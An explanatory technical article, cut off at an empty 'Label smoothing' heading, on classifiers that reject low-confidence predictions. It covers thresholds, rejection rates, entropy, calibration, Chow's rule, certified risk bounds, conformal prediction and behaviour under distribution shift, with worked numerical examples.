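# Rejecting low-confidence predictions: what threshold choice, rejection rate and entropy show about a classifier on unfamiliar inputs

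## How a confidence threshold works and what is counted

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as a photograph to one of ten kinds of object or a chest scan to "infected" or "clear". By default it returns an answer for every input, even a photograph that is too blurred to read or shows something not on the list. Classification with a reject option, also called selective classification, withholds any answer whose score is too low and passes the input to a person or another procedure. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) traces most of the research to papers that C.-K. Chow published in 1957 and 1970. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives two typical uses: a diagnostic network with low confidence should hand the case to a doctor, and a car should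 rely more on its other sensors when its camera network cannot determine whether the road is clear.

The rejection rate is the share of inputs that a classifier rejects. Developers often report it and treat a higher rate on unfamiliar inputs as a sign of safety, but whether they are right depends on what the rate counts.

### From scores to a decision

A neural network built for classification ends in a row of raw scores, one per class, which the field calls logits. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the row into probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. For K classes with logits z₁ to z_K, the probability of class k is

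$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a network trained on three classes gives a picture the logits 3 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox. The exponentials are 20.1, 2.7 and 1.0, and dividing each by their sum, 23.8, gives probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4%. The network predicts "cat", and the confidence of that prediction is the largest class probability, 84%.

The rejection rule compares that one number with a fixed threshold, τ:

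$$\text{output}(x) = \begin{cases} \text{the most probable class} & \text{if } \max_k p_k(x) \ge \tau \\ \text{reject} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the model's highest softmax score for a picture is for "cat" and lies between 0.8 and 0.9, the system answers "cat" at a threshold of τ = 0.8 but rejects the picture at τ = 0.9. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, call this score the softmax response and describe it as old folklore among people who work with neural networks. The developer fixes τ before use, and the rule then handles each input separately, using only the model's output and not the true label, which is unknown at that point.

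### Coverage, risk and entropy

After the system has worked through a set of inputs, the rejection rate is the share of all inputs that it rejected. Coverage is the share that it accepted, so the two always add up to one. Selective risk is the error rate among the accepted predictions only:

$$\text{selective risk} = \frac{\text{wrong predictions accepted}}{\text{all predictions accepted}}$$

A selective risk means little without the corresponding coverage, because a system can easily achieve a low risk by hardly ever answering. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, observe that a model is inadequate in practice if it answers nearly always but with low accuracy, or if it has high accuracy but rarely answers.

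The rejection rate is also easier to obtain than the selective risk because it requires no labels. Anyone with access to a running system can compute it right away. To compute the selective risk, someone must find out which of the accepted answers were wrong.

Predictive entropy describes how spread out the whole row of probabilities is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability, and it is highest, at ln K, when all K classes are equally probable. For the cat, dog and fox picture, it is 0.52, compared with a maximum of ln 3, or about 1.10.

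Entropy and confidence usually move together, but they can disagree. Take ten classes and a confidence of 0.5. If the other half of the probability sits on a single rival class, the entropy is 0.69. If it spreads evenly over the nine remaining classes, the entropy is 1.79. A confidence threshold treats these two outputs alike, while an entropy threshold may accept one and reject the other. (With only two classes the disagreement disappears, because both scores put all inputs in the same order.)

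Some systems apply the threshold to entropy. *MedBayes-Lite* (2025), a design for clinical decision support, divides the entropy by its maximum so that the result lies between 0 and 1 whatever the number of classes. It then subtracts the result from one and defers any case that scores below τ. Researchers also average entropy over a whole test set and compare the averages for clean and altered inputs, which, like measuring the rejection rate, requires no labels.

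### Calibration and ranking

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy. In Guo and colleagues' example, if a calibrated classifier makes 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be right. They found that the deep networks of 2017 were poorly calibrated, with confidence well above accuracy in their main example. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues found in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) that the most recent image models at the time were among the best calibrated, so overconfidence on familiar data is not a fixed property of neural networks.

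Ranking is a different property, and it is the one that matters for rejection. It describes how well a score places wrong predictions below right ones, whatever the score's values. Critics had attacked the softmax response as a poor estimate of probability. Geifman and El-Yaniv defended it by arguing that a rejection rule needs a coherent order and does not need true probabilities.

A small calculation shows why. Suppose someone squares every confidence that a well-calibrated model outputs, so that 0.9 becomes 0.81 and 0.8 becomes 0.64. The new numbers are badly calibrated, but their order is intact, and a threshold of 0.64 now accepts exactly the inputs that a threshold of 0.8 accepted before. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, state the general result: a recalibration that preserves the order of the scores leaves the accuracy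 at every level of coverage unchanged. (Temperature scaling, the most common recalibration method, divides all logits by one constant. With several classes it can reorder inputs a little, and they found that it left selective performance largely as it was.)

If the threshold stays at 0.8 after the squaring, the classifier also rejects every prediction whose original confidence was between 0.80 and 0.89. This raises the rejection rate, but the classifier separates correct predictions from incorrect ones no better than before.

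A model that gives every prediction a confidence of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't rank the predictions, so any threshold either accepts all of them or rejects all of them.

Confidence in real networks can also be a poor estimate of the chance of being right, yet still tend to be higher for right predictions than for wrong ones. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) trained a network on handwritten digits. Its wrong predictions had an average confidence of 86%, but a randomly chosen right prediction had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 97% of the time. A threshold can therefore help separate the two.

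### Ambiguous inputs, corrupted inputs and unseen classes

Hendrickx and colleagues describe two reasons to reject an input: it is hard to tell which known class it belongs to (ambiguity rejection), or it is unlike anything in the training data (novelty rejection).

Ambiguity arises where classes overlap, as with a scrawled digit that could be a 4 or a 9. More training data will not settle such a case, because the information is missing from the input. Ambiguity also arises where the model is too simple for the task, for instance when it draws a straight boundary between classes separated by a curve. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues add mislabelled training examples to the causes. Novelty comes from gaps in the training set, broken sensors, gradual change in the world, and inputs designed to mislead the model.

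A confidence threshold returns the same "reject" whether an input is novel or ambiguous. Other methods can distinguish the two, such as conformal prediction, which outputs a set of plausible labels instead of a single label. In two-class problems, Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues interpret an empty set as a sign of novelty and a set containing both labels as a sign of ambiguity.

A standard neural classifier learns how probable each class is given the input, but not how probable the input itself is. Hendrickx and colleagues therefore list such models as suited to ambiguity rejection only. Using a confidence threshold to catch novel inputs relies on confidence being low for those inputs, which training does not ensure. Hendrycks and Gimpel did find lower confidence on average for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones, but their digit network also gave random noise an average confidence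 of 91%. In tests of *VX-One* (2026), a security-triage classifier, the median confidence was at least 0.999 on five of the seven categories held out of training, with almost no rejections at a fixed threshold.

Only some unfamiliar inputs have a correct answer among the classes a model knows. A corrupted input does, because noise, blur or rotation has altered it without changing its label. This is covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the categories stay the same. In semantic shift, new categories appear, and an input from one of them has no correct class for the model to choose. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) illustrates covariate shift with a vision system operating at night, when the categories may be familiar but performance could well suffer. Its example of semantic shift is a system that encounters a bicycle when "bicycle" is not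 among its concepts. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that both shifts can occur together when a system moves to a new setting.

Rejection has very different effects on corrupted inputs and inputs from unseen classes. The model may still classify a corrupted input correctly, in which case rejecting the prediction discards a correct answer. When the input comes from an unseen class, every accepted prediction is wrong, and the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) states that the model "should not make any prediction".

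### Four outcomes behind one rate

Each prediction is right or wrong, and the rule accepts or rejects it, which gives four possible outcomes. *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection* (Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević, 2015) bases all its measures on these outcomes. *Objective Evaluation of Deep Uncertainty Predictions for COVID-19 Detection* (2020) calls them true certainty (right and accepted), false certainty (wrong and accepted), true uncertainty (wrong and rejected) and false uncertainty (right and rejected). False certainty is the dangerous outcome because the people who use the prediction get no warning.

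The rejection rate is the number of rejected predictions, both right and wrong, divided by the number of inputs. The rate alone doesn't show how many of the rejected predictions were wrong.

Two hypothetical models, A and B, classify the same 1,000 corrupted inputs. Each would make 400 errors if it answered everything, and each rejects 400 inputs. Model A rejects 350 of the inputs it would get wrong. Model B rejects at random, so about 160 of its rejections would have been errors, the same proportion as in the whole set.

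| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right, accepted | 550 | 360 |
| Wrong, accepted | 50 | 240 |
| Right, rejected | 50 | 240 |
| Wrong, rejected | 350 | 160 |
| Rejection rate | 40% | 40% |
| Selective risk | 8.3% | 40% |

Models A and B have the same rejection rate, but Model A is wrong on 50 of the 600 predictions it accepts, while Model B is wrong on 240 of 600. Model B's error rate is 40%, the same as it would have been with no rejection rule, so sending 400 cases to human reviewers did not improve its accuracy on the cases it accepted. At the extremes, a model with 400 errors and 400 rejections could reject every error and have a selective risk of zero, or reject only correct predictions and have a selective risk of 67%.

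Condessa and colleagues show that when two rules reject equally many of a classifier's predictions, the rule that keeps more right predictions is better, whatever the penalties for errors and rejections, as long as a rejection is penalized no more than an error. Their "rejection quality", which can be computed from the four counts, is the ratio of wrong to right predictions among those rejected, divided by the same ratio in the whole data set. Model A scores 10.5, and model B scores exactly 1, the value expected from random rejection.

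Scores that reject the same share of predictions can let through different numbers of errors. In *ShiftGuard* (2026), an image classifier made 708 errors on 10,000 test images, and three scores were compared at a rejection rate of 50%. Accepting the 5,000 predictions with the lowest entropy let through 8 errors. A score based on the distance between an image's internal features and those of known examples let through 48, and a score that combined three signals let through 34. Random rejection would have let through about 354, so all three scores ranked errors well, but the number of accepted errors still differed by up to a factor of six.

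The same arithmetic shows what can lie behind a rise in rejections. Write e for the model's error rate before any rejection, s for the share of its wrong predictions that the rule rejects, and f for the share of its right predictions that the rule rejects. Then

$$\text{rejection rate} = e \cdot s + (1 - e) \cdot f$$

For model A this is 0.4 × 0.875 + 0.6 × 0.083, and for model B it is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4. When corruption raises the rejection rate, the model may be making more errors while the rule rejects the same share of them, or the rule may be rejecting a larger share of the errors. The rule may also be rejecting more correct answers, which loses those answers without improving safety. *Detection of AI generated images using combined uncertainty measures* (Yumlembam, Issac and colleagues, 2025) avoids this ambiguity by counting s and f separately. Its detector, trained on pictures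 from one image generator and tested on pictures from others, rejected about 70% of its wrong predictions on the new sources, along with some correct ones.

Every prediction on an unseen class is wrong, so e equals 1 in the formula and the rejection rate equals s, the share of errors caught. Selective risk is useless here because it stays at 100% however good the rule is. A rule that rejects every input also gets a perfect s, so s needs to be read alongside the rejection rate on familiar inputs.

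Whatever the rejection rate or average entropy, we still need to count whether the rejected predictions are the wrong ones. Jaeger, Lüth and Klein (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, found that largely separate research fields share the goal of detecting a classifier's failures in real use but test for it under separate protocols. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) reports that a score's success at calibration, or at spotting unfamiliar inputs, does not reliably indicate how well it catches misclassified inputs.

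## When thresholding is the best rule, and how a threshold is chosen

No rejection rule does better than comparing one number with a fixed threshold if the model's probabilities are true. This means that among all inputs exactly like a given one, the share in each class equals the probability the model outputs for that class. C.-K. Chow proved this in 1957, and in 1970 he added a formula that relates rejections to errors. Agrawala (1977), *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, reprints both papers.

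### Chow's rule

Let a wrong answer cost 1, a right answer nothing and a rejection c. The value of c might be the price of a human review as a fraction of the damage from an error. Let m be the true probability of the most probable class for some input. Answering with that class is wrong with probability 1 − m, so it costs 1 − m on average, and any other class would cost more. Rejecting costs c. Rejection is therefore the cheaper choice when 1 − m is greater than c, which gives the rule

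$$\text{reject if } m < 1 - c, \quad \text{so} \quad \tau = 1 - c$$

If an error costs $500 and a review costs $20, c is 20/500 = 0.04 and τ is 1 − c = 0.96. The most probable of K classes always has a probability of at least 1/K, so the system should never reject an input when c is more than 1 − 1/K. With two classes, this means it should always answer if a review costs more than half as much as an error.

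The rule has this form only when all errors carry the same penalty. Chow's 1957 paper allowed a separate penalty for each kind of mistake, because misreading a four as an asterisk may do less harm than misreading it as a nine. The best rule then compares the expected penalty of every possible answer with the penalty for rejection. Take a chest scan where the penalty is 10 for a missed infection, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for a rejection. If the probability of infection is 8%, the expected penalty is 0.8 for answering "clear" and 0.92 for answering "infected", so the system should reject the scan even though the model is 92% confident. If the probability of infection is 60%, the expected penalty for answering "infected" is only 0.4, so the system should answer at 60% confidence, although any single confidence threshold that rejected the first scan would reject this one too.

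### Fixing a cost, a risk or a coverage

Costs can be hard to state. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of assigning a cost to disengaging a car's autopilot. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, point to applications where errors and rejections are measured in different physical units. A developer can avoid stating costs by limiting selective risk and maximizing coverage, or by setting a minimum coverage and minimizing selective risk.

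Franc and colleagues proved that all three formulations lead to the same kind of rule. It accepts an input if the chance of error is below a cut-off and rejects it if the chance is above. For inputs exactly at the cut-off, it accepts a fixed fraction at random. When coverage is fixed, this rule is best because any other kind of rule accepts some inputs with a higher chance of error than an equal share of inputs it rejects. Swapping the two groups would remove errors without changing coverage.

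A small example shows how the formulations coincide. Suppose a model's probabilities are the true ones, and its confidence is 0.98 on 80% of inputs, 0.80 on 15% and 0.55 on 5%. If it answered everything, it would be wrong on 6.85% of inputs. If the developer asks for 90% coverage, the best rule accepts all the inputs at 0.98 and a random two thirds of those at 0.80. Out of 100 inputs, it accepts 90 and gets 3.6 of them wrong on average, a selective risk of 4%. A developer who set a limit of 4% on selective risk and maximised coverage would get the same rule. A rejection cost of c = 0.20 also allows this rule, because it puts τ at exactly 0.80, where accepting and rejecting have the same expected cost.

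If a model's probabilities are accurate, a threshold of 0.8 limits each accepted prediction's chance of being wrong to 20%. Selective risk is the average over all accepted predictions, so it can be lower. In this example, some accepted predictions have a 20% chance of being wrong, but only 4% of all accepted predictions are wrong.

For a target risk or a target coverage, the score only has to rank inputs by their chance of error. Franc and colleagues call such a score a proper uncertainty score. The formula τ = 1 − c compares the score with an actual cost, so the score must also be calibrated.

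Chow's proof requires more than calibration, however. A calibrated model could give every input a confidence of 0.6 but be right every time on half of them and only 20% of the time on the other half. A rule based on the true probabilities could reject just the second half and make no errors on the inputs it accepts.

### What the rejection curve says about errors

Chow's 1970 paper, in Agrawala's collection, shows that when the classifier's probabilities are the true ones, the error rate can be calculated from how the rejection rate changes with the threshold. Here t = 1 − τ is the highest chance of error that the rule accepts, and R is the rejection rate. E is the share of all inputs that the system accepts and gets wrong, which equals selective risk multiplied by coverage.

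Now make the rule slightly stricter, so that t falls by a tiny amount. The inputs that the system newly rejects all sat just inside the old cut-off, so each had a chance of error of almost exactly t. If they make up a share dR of all inputs, rejecting them removes errors amounting to t times dR:

$$dE = -t \, dR$$

At t = 0 the system accepts only inputs that it cannot get wrong, so E is zero. Adding up the small changes from there gives the error at any threshold:

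$$E(t) = -\int_0^t s \, dR(s)$$

The minus sign is needed because R falls as the cut-off rises. The right-hand side contains only rejection rates at different cut-offs, which can be measured without labels. Chow recommended the formula because finding errors in a large test usually required human inspection, while the machine could count its own rejections.

For the model in the example above, the formula gives these values:

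| Threshold τ | Rejection rate | Accepted and wrong (E) | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 6.85% | 6.85% |
| 0.6 | 5% | 4.60% | 4.84% |
| 0.9 | 20% | 1.60% | 2.00% |

Rejecting the inputs at 0.55 confidence removes one error for every 2.2 rejections. Removing one error takes five rejections among the inputs at 0.80, and would take fifty among those at 0.98. Chow noted that designers of recognition systems commonly found that removing the last few errors required excessive rejection.

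When confidences are true probabilities, a rise in rejections is also good evidence that the model gives lower confidence to inputs it is more likely to get wrong. Suppose blur makes some pictures harder to classify, so that a quarter of the inputs that had a confidence of 0.98 now have 0.55, and the model is right on 55% of them. At τ = 0.9 the rejection rate rises from 20% to 40%. Without rejection the model would be wrong on 15.5% of inputs, but its selective risk is still 2% because the rule rejects all the inputs that became harder.

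Suppose instead that the blur lowers accuracy on the inputs at 0.98 to 70% but doesn't change the model's outputs. The rejection rate is still 20%, and average entropy and everything else the system can measure without labels also stay the same. Chow's formula still gives E as 1.6%, but the true value is now 24%. Selective risk has risen from 2% to 30%, and the rule rejects 18% of the model's errors, down from 77%.

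Inaccurate probabilities were a known problem by 1972. Fukunaga and Kessell (1972) used artificial data, modelled on measurements of the letters A and B, to simulate a designer who knows the general form of the data but has to estimate the details from a sample. The error rate they computed from the rejections was far below the actual error rate. They also calculated that a designer needed at least ten samples per measured dimension for performance reasonably close to the optimum.

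A modern network can show the same gap on clean data. The image classifier in *ShiftGuard* had an average confidence of 0.981 on 1,000 images it had not trained on. If its confidence had matched its accuracy, it would have been wrong on 1.9% of them, but it was wrong on 7.6%, four times as many. Estimating accuracy from unlabelled data therefore requires a further assumption about how confidence and accuracy are related.

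### Four ways to pick a number

Developers set τ in several ways, which differ in how much data they need and in what they control.

| Way of choosing τ | Labels needed | What it controls on familiar data |
|---|---|---|
| A round number, such as 0.9 | None | Nothing in particular |
| A cost ratio, τ = 1 − c | Enough to check calibration | Average cost, if the probabilities are true |
| A fixed share of clean data | None | The rejection rate |
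| A certified bound | Often hundreds | An upper limit on selective risk |

A round number such as τ = 0.9 is the easiest threshold to choose, but it is the hardest to interpret because rejection rates depend on the scale of a model's confidence values. Two models that rank their errors equally well can have very different rejection rates at τ = 0.9 because one outputs higher confidence values throughout.

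A threshold set from a cost ratio will be too low if the model is overconfident. If a review costs a tenth as much as an error, the threshold is 0.9. But if predictions made at 0.9 confidence are right only 75% of the time, the developer will accept some that should have gone to a reviewer. Recalibration, often by temperature scaling, can reduce overconfidence on familiar data. Overconfidence can also differ between classes, and then a separate threshold for each class works better than a single one.

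To reject a fixed share of clean data, the developer sorts the confidences on a clean sample and sets τ at, say, the value below which 10% of them fall. This requires no labels or calibration. It also gives two models the same rejection rate on clean data, so a stricter starting threshold cannot explain any later difference between them on corrupted data. It does not control errors, though, because a good classifier and a bad one both reject 10%. In *ShiftGuard*, rejecting the 1,000 least confident of 10,000 test images removed 425 of the 708 errors, along with 575 correct predictions. The 9,000 accepted predictions still had a selective risk of 3.1%. Rejecting 3,000 images lowered it to 0.6%.

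### Certifying a threshold

To limit selective risk, the developer needs labelled examples that the model did not train on, called calibration data. The simplest approach is to pick the lowest threshold at which the error rate among accepted calibration examples meets the target. This tends to give too low a threshold, because the error rate in a sample may be below the true rate by chance. A certified threshold accounts for this sampling error.

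Suppose a developer fixes one threshold in advance, and the system accepts n calibration examples and gets k of them wrong. The exact binomial bound is the error rate b at which a result this good or better would have only a small probability, δ:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j} b^j (1-b)^{n-j} = \delta$$

If the true selective risk were higher than b, seeing so few errors would be even less likely. With δ = 0.05, the developer can state with 95% confidence that selective risk is at most b, meaning the method gives too low a bound for at most one calibration set in twenty. Geifman and El-Yaniv chose this bound because it is the tightest possible in this setting, whereas simpler formulas only approximate it.

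With no errors among the accepted examples, the equation reduces to (1 − b)ⁿ = δ. To certify a risk of 5% at 95% confidence, the developer needs n to be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.95, or 58.4, which means 59 accepted examples without an error. Certifying 1% takes 299. If one accepted example is an error, certifying 5% takes 93. These figures count only accepted examples, so if the system rejects half its inputs, the developer has to label about twice as many.

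The calculation no longer holds if the developer tries many thresholds and keeps the best. Each threshold has a 5% chance of a bound that is too low, and choosing the most favourable result makes it more likely that the developer picks one of these. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of thresholds tried, so that all the bounds hold at once with the stated confidence.

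Geifman and El-Yaniv keep that number small with a search that halves the range at each step:

1. Sort the m calibration examples by confidence.
2. Take the confidence of the middle example as a trial threshold.
3. Count how many examples the threshold accepts and how many of those are wrong.
4. Compute the binomial bound, using δ divided by the number of steps in the whole search, which is log₂ m rounded up.
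5. If the bound is below the target risk, move to the lower half of the range to accept more. Otherwise, move to the upper half.
6. Repeat from the new midpoint until the steps run out, and return the last threshold with its bound.

With 5,000 examples the search takes 13 steps, so it divides δ by 13 rather than 5,000. At 95% confidence, certifying a risk of at most 5% then takes 109 accepted examples with no errors among them, compared with 59 for a single preset threshold. The guarantee holds for any score. If the score ranks errors badly, the system has to reject more examples to meet the target, and the search may end with a bound far from the target.

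Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the procedure with δ = 0.001, a confidence of 99.9%. On CIFAR-10, which has small pictures in ten classes, their network was right 93.5% of the time. They chose thresholds on about 5,000 labelled pictures and checked them on another 5,000. With a target risk of 1%, the system accepted 78.6% of the new pictures and was wrong on 0.92% of those. With a target of 5%, it accepted 96.0% on CIFAR-10 but only 44.5% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the 5% target led to 42.8% acceptance with one network and 48.8% with a more accurate one. The observed risk stayed below the certified bound in every test they reported.

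Once the developer has fixed the risk in this way, the rejection rate is a fair measure of a classifier's quality on familiar data. For example, the better of two ImageNet networks rejected fewer inputs. The procedure is still in use, and *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) restates it and its guarantee for automatic data-labeling systems.

### How much calibration data it takes

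*ShiftGuard* compared five scores when labels are scarce: confidence, entropy, an image's distance from known examples, and two combinations of these. It tried 21 thresholds for each score and calibrated on 250, 500 or 1,000 images, which makes 315 rules. Dividing δ = 0.05 by 315 makes each bound stricter, so certifying a risk of at most 5% takes 171 accepted images with no errors, compared with 59 for a single preset threshold.

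The classifier was wrong on 7.1% of the test images. The table gives the share of test images that the certified rules accepted for a target risk of 5%. "Not certified" means no threshold passed, so the system had to reject everything.

| Score | 250 images | 500 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 70.8% | 80.4% | 84.8% |
| Entropy | 70.8% | 80.6% | 84.8% |
| Confidence, entropy and distance | Not certified | 67.7% | 80.6% |
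| Distance | Not certified | Not certified | 62.0% |

With the same model and target risk, the rejection rate for the entropy score fell from 29% to 15% only because the developer had more calibration labels. A high rejection rate under a certified threshold can therefore result from a small calibration set as well as from a cautious or weak model.

The arithmetic of the bound explains the results for 250 images. A rule that accepted between 171 and 219 of them could pass only if it made no errors, because a single error raised the requirement to 220 accepted images. Thresholds on confidence or entropy could accept about 70% of the images without an error, but thresholds on distance could not. Poor ranking does more harm when there are few labels, because one confident mistake is enough to disqualify a threshold.

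The certified rules were also safer than required. With 1,000 calibration images, the entropy rule accepted 846, and the classifier got 15 of those wrong (1.8%). The bound on risk was 4.0%, and the risk on test images was 2.05%. If the developer had fixed that threshold in advance, the bound would have been about 2.7%, so much of the gap comes from trying 315 rules at once. Trying fewer rules would have allowed more coverage with the same guarantee.

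These results come from a single training run of one network on one data set. The two smaller calibration sets are subsets of the largest, so the three are not independent repetitions. Despite its name, *ShiftGuard* contains no experiments on shifted or corrupted images.

The guarantee covers the average over accepted predictions, not each class separately. Before any rejection, *ShiftGuard*'s classifier recognised 97.1% of cars but only 83.7% of cats. With a certified overall risk of 5%, the error rate among accepted pictures of cats could still be higher.

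### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction also uses labelled calibration data, but it controls how often a set of predicted labels misses the true one. Suppose a model decides whether a scan is "infected" or "clear", and a developer has 99 labelled scans and wants an error level ε of 5%. For each labelled scan, the developer computes a strangeness score, for example one minus the model's probability for the true label. For a new scan, the system computes the score under each possible label, and drops a label if no more than four of the 99 calibration scans score at least as high. The remaining labels form the prediction set, which misses the true label at most 5% of the time on average.

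Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues turn this into a rejection rule for two-class problems by accepting only sets with exactly one label. With the strangeness score above, the rule is an ordinary confidence threshold whose value comes from the calibration data. The system keeps every label whose probability is at least some cut-off q, and it rejects the prediction if it keeps both labels or neither. If q is below one half, it keeps both labels when confidence is 1 − q or less. If q is above one half, it keeps neither label when confidence is below q.

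The 5% is not the selective risk. An empty set always misses the true label and a set with both labels never does, so all other misses come from single-label sets. The error rate among accepted predictions is therefore

$$\text{selective risk} = \frac{\varepsilon - P(\text{empty set})}{P(\text{single label})}$$

If 40% of the sets have one label and 60% have both, an ε of 5% gives a selective risk of 12.5%. If 3% are empty and 90% have one label, the same ε gives 2.2%. When there are no empty sets, ε equals Chow's E, the share of all inputs that the system accepts and gets wrong. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues found that earlier papers had used several formulas for the error rate of single-label sets, none of them correct for the setting in which it appeared.

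The formula also lets a developer estimate the error rate among single-label predictions without new labels. The estimate is (nε − e)/s for a batch of n inputs, of which e gave empty sets and s gave single labels. Like Chow's formula, it derives an error rate from counts of rejections, but it doesn't require true probabilities. It works with any model, however badly calibrated, as long as the new inputs resemble the calibration data. In the experiments of Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues, the estimate became noisy at high values of ε, probably because few predictions were accepted and many sets were empty.

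This method cannot produce every rejection rate. On one data set with a simple nearest-neighbour model, at most about 40% of the prediction sets had a single label at any ε, so the system always rejected at least about 60% of inputs. Some rejection rates also occurred at two values of ε with different error rates, and the smaller ε is then the better choice. With a fixed calibration set, the stated ε holds only on average over possible calibration sets. A guarantee for the calibration set in use needs a second number, the confidence that this set is not an unlucky one, just as the binomial bound needs δ.

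### When new data differ from the calibration data

Each of these guarantees assumes that new data come from the same source as the calibration data. The binomial bound requires independent draws from a single distribution. Conformal prediction requires exchangeability, a slightly weaker condition under which every order of the examples is equally likely. Neither method checks whether its condition holds. In the example where accuracy at a confidence of 0.98 fell to 70%, a developer could have certified τ = 0.9 at a risk of 5% on clean data. After the change, the selective risk would be 30% despite the certificate. *ShiftGuard* points out that accuracy can shift even on a new test set collected in nominally the same way.

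Reweighting can restore a guarantee when only the mix of inputs has changed. Suppose a hospital calibrates on 1,000 accepted scans, 800 from new machines and 200 from old ones. The error rate is 2% on the new-machine scans and 10% on the old-machine scans, so the selective risk is 3.6%. At a second hospital, old machines produce 60% of the accepted scans, so the same threshold gives a selective risk of 6.8%. The developer can calculate this from the first hospital's labels by counting each old-machine scan three times, because such scans are three times as common at the second hospital, and each new-machine scan as half a scan.

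The developer can also get an exact bound by keeping all 200 old-machine scans and a random sixth of the others. The 333 or so scans kept have the second hospital's mix, so the binomial bound applies to them as if they came from there, although it is looser because two thirds of the data have been discarded. Conformal prediction can use the same weights when it compares a new score with the calibration scores.

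Reweighting the calibration data works under three conditions. The developer must know how much more common each kind of input has become, which is easy for two types of machine but difficult for photographs, where estimating it adds errors. The chance of each label for any given input must be the same as before. The calibration data must also contain every kind of input the system will receive. If the first hospital had no old machines, no weight could make up for the missing scans. Severe blur or a class that is absent from the calibration images causes the same problem, so reweighting helps least with the most unfamiliar inputs.

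*SafePredict* (Kocak, Ramirez and colleagues, 2017) keeps the long-run error rate among the answers given at or below a target. It makes no assumption about the data, which may change or even be chosen by an opponent, but it needs the true label after every prediction. The method answers with a certain probability, and after each input it raises that probability a little if the underlying model was right or lowers it a lot if the model was wrong. With a target error rate of 5%, one error cancels the effect of 19 right answers. If the model's own error rate is below the target, the method refuses to answer only a finite number of times.

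*SafePredict* uses past errors to decide when to refuse, without identifying which inputs are difficult, although Kocak and colleagues found that combining it with a confidence threshold often reduced the number of refusals. In the example above, it would refuse almost everything after accuracy fell, until the model improved. It needs the true label for every input, including those it refused, and a system that uses a classifier because labels are expensive will seldom have them.

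## Why confidence and entropy can stay unchanged on unfamiliar inputs

Without labels for new data, a developer can monitor only the model's scores, such as confidence and entropy. An unfamiliar input changes these scores only if it changes the logits. The scores also depend on factors unrelated to the input, such as the overall size of the logits and how the developer trained the network.

### The scale of the logits

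Dividing all the logits by the same positive number T, the temperature, changes the confidence but not the predicted class:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

With two classes, confidence depends only on the gap between the two logits. If the gap is 3, the confidence is 0.953 at a temperature of 1. Raising the temperature to 1.5 shrinks the gap to 2 and lowers the confidence to 0.881. A threshold of τ = 0.9 therefore accepts the input at the lower temperature and rejects it at the higher one, although the model itself has not changed.

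A two-class system accepts an input when the original gap is at least T ln(τ/(1 − τ)). For τ = 0.9 this is 2.20 at T = 1 and 3.30 at T = 1.5, so raising the temperature has the same effect as raising the threshold. A higher temperature can also exaggerate the effect of corruption. Suppose 5% of clean images have a gap below 2.20 and another 10% have a gap between 2.20 and 3.30, and blur raises these shares to 15% and 30%. The rejection rate then rises by 10 percentage points at T = 1 (from 5% to 15%) and by 30 points at T = 1.5 (from 15% to 45%), even though the model makes the same predictions. The difference disappears if the developer chooses τ separately at each temperature so that the system rejects the same share of clean images.

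Temperature scaling uses T to correct overconfidence. The developer leaves the trained network unchanged and chooses the T that minimizes the average of −ln p on labelled validation data, where p is the probability of the true class. Since −ln p is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.01, a network that makes confident mistakes gets a lower loss at a higher T. Guo and colleagues assume that the validation and test data come from the same distribution. The fitted T is the same for blurred and clean images, so it cannot correct overconfidence that appears only on blurred images.

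The logits grow too large because a network that already classifies almost all its training images correctly can still reduce its training loss by becoming more confident. During one phase of a training run on CIFAR-100, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27%, but the loss on those images rose because the network's probabilities became less realistic.

With three or more classes, changing the temperature can also change how inputs rank by confidence. At T = 1, an input with logits 2, 1 and −10 has a confidence of 0.73, and one with logits 2, 0.2 and 0.2 has 0.75. At T = 3, the confidences are 0.58 and 0.48, so the order is reversed. Fitting T does not favour the ranking that gives errors the lowest confidence.

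Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, shows that a model's owner can also lower confidence on purpose. The owner trains the model to be uncertain about a chosen group of inputs while keeping its accuracy high, and can then cite the low confidence to deny service to the people those inputs represent. As a defence, Rabanser proposes a calibration audit, which can detect that accuracy in the targeted group is well above confidence, and a cryptographic proof that the audited model is the one in use.

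### Label smoothing

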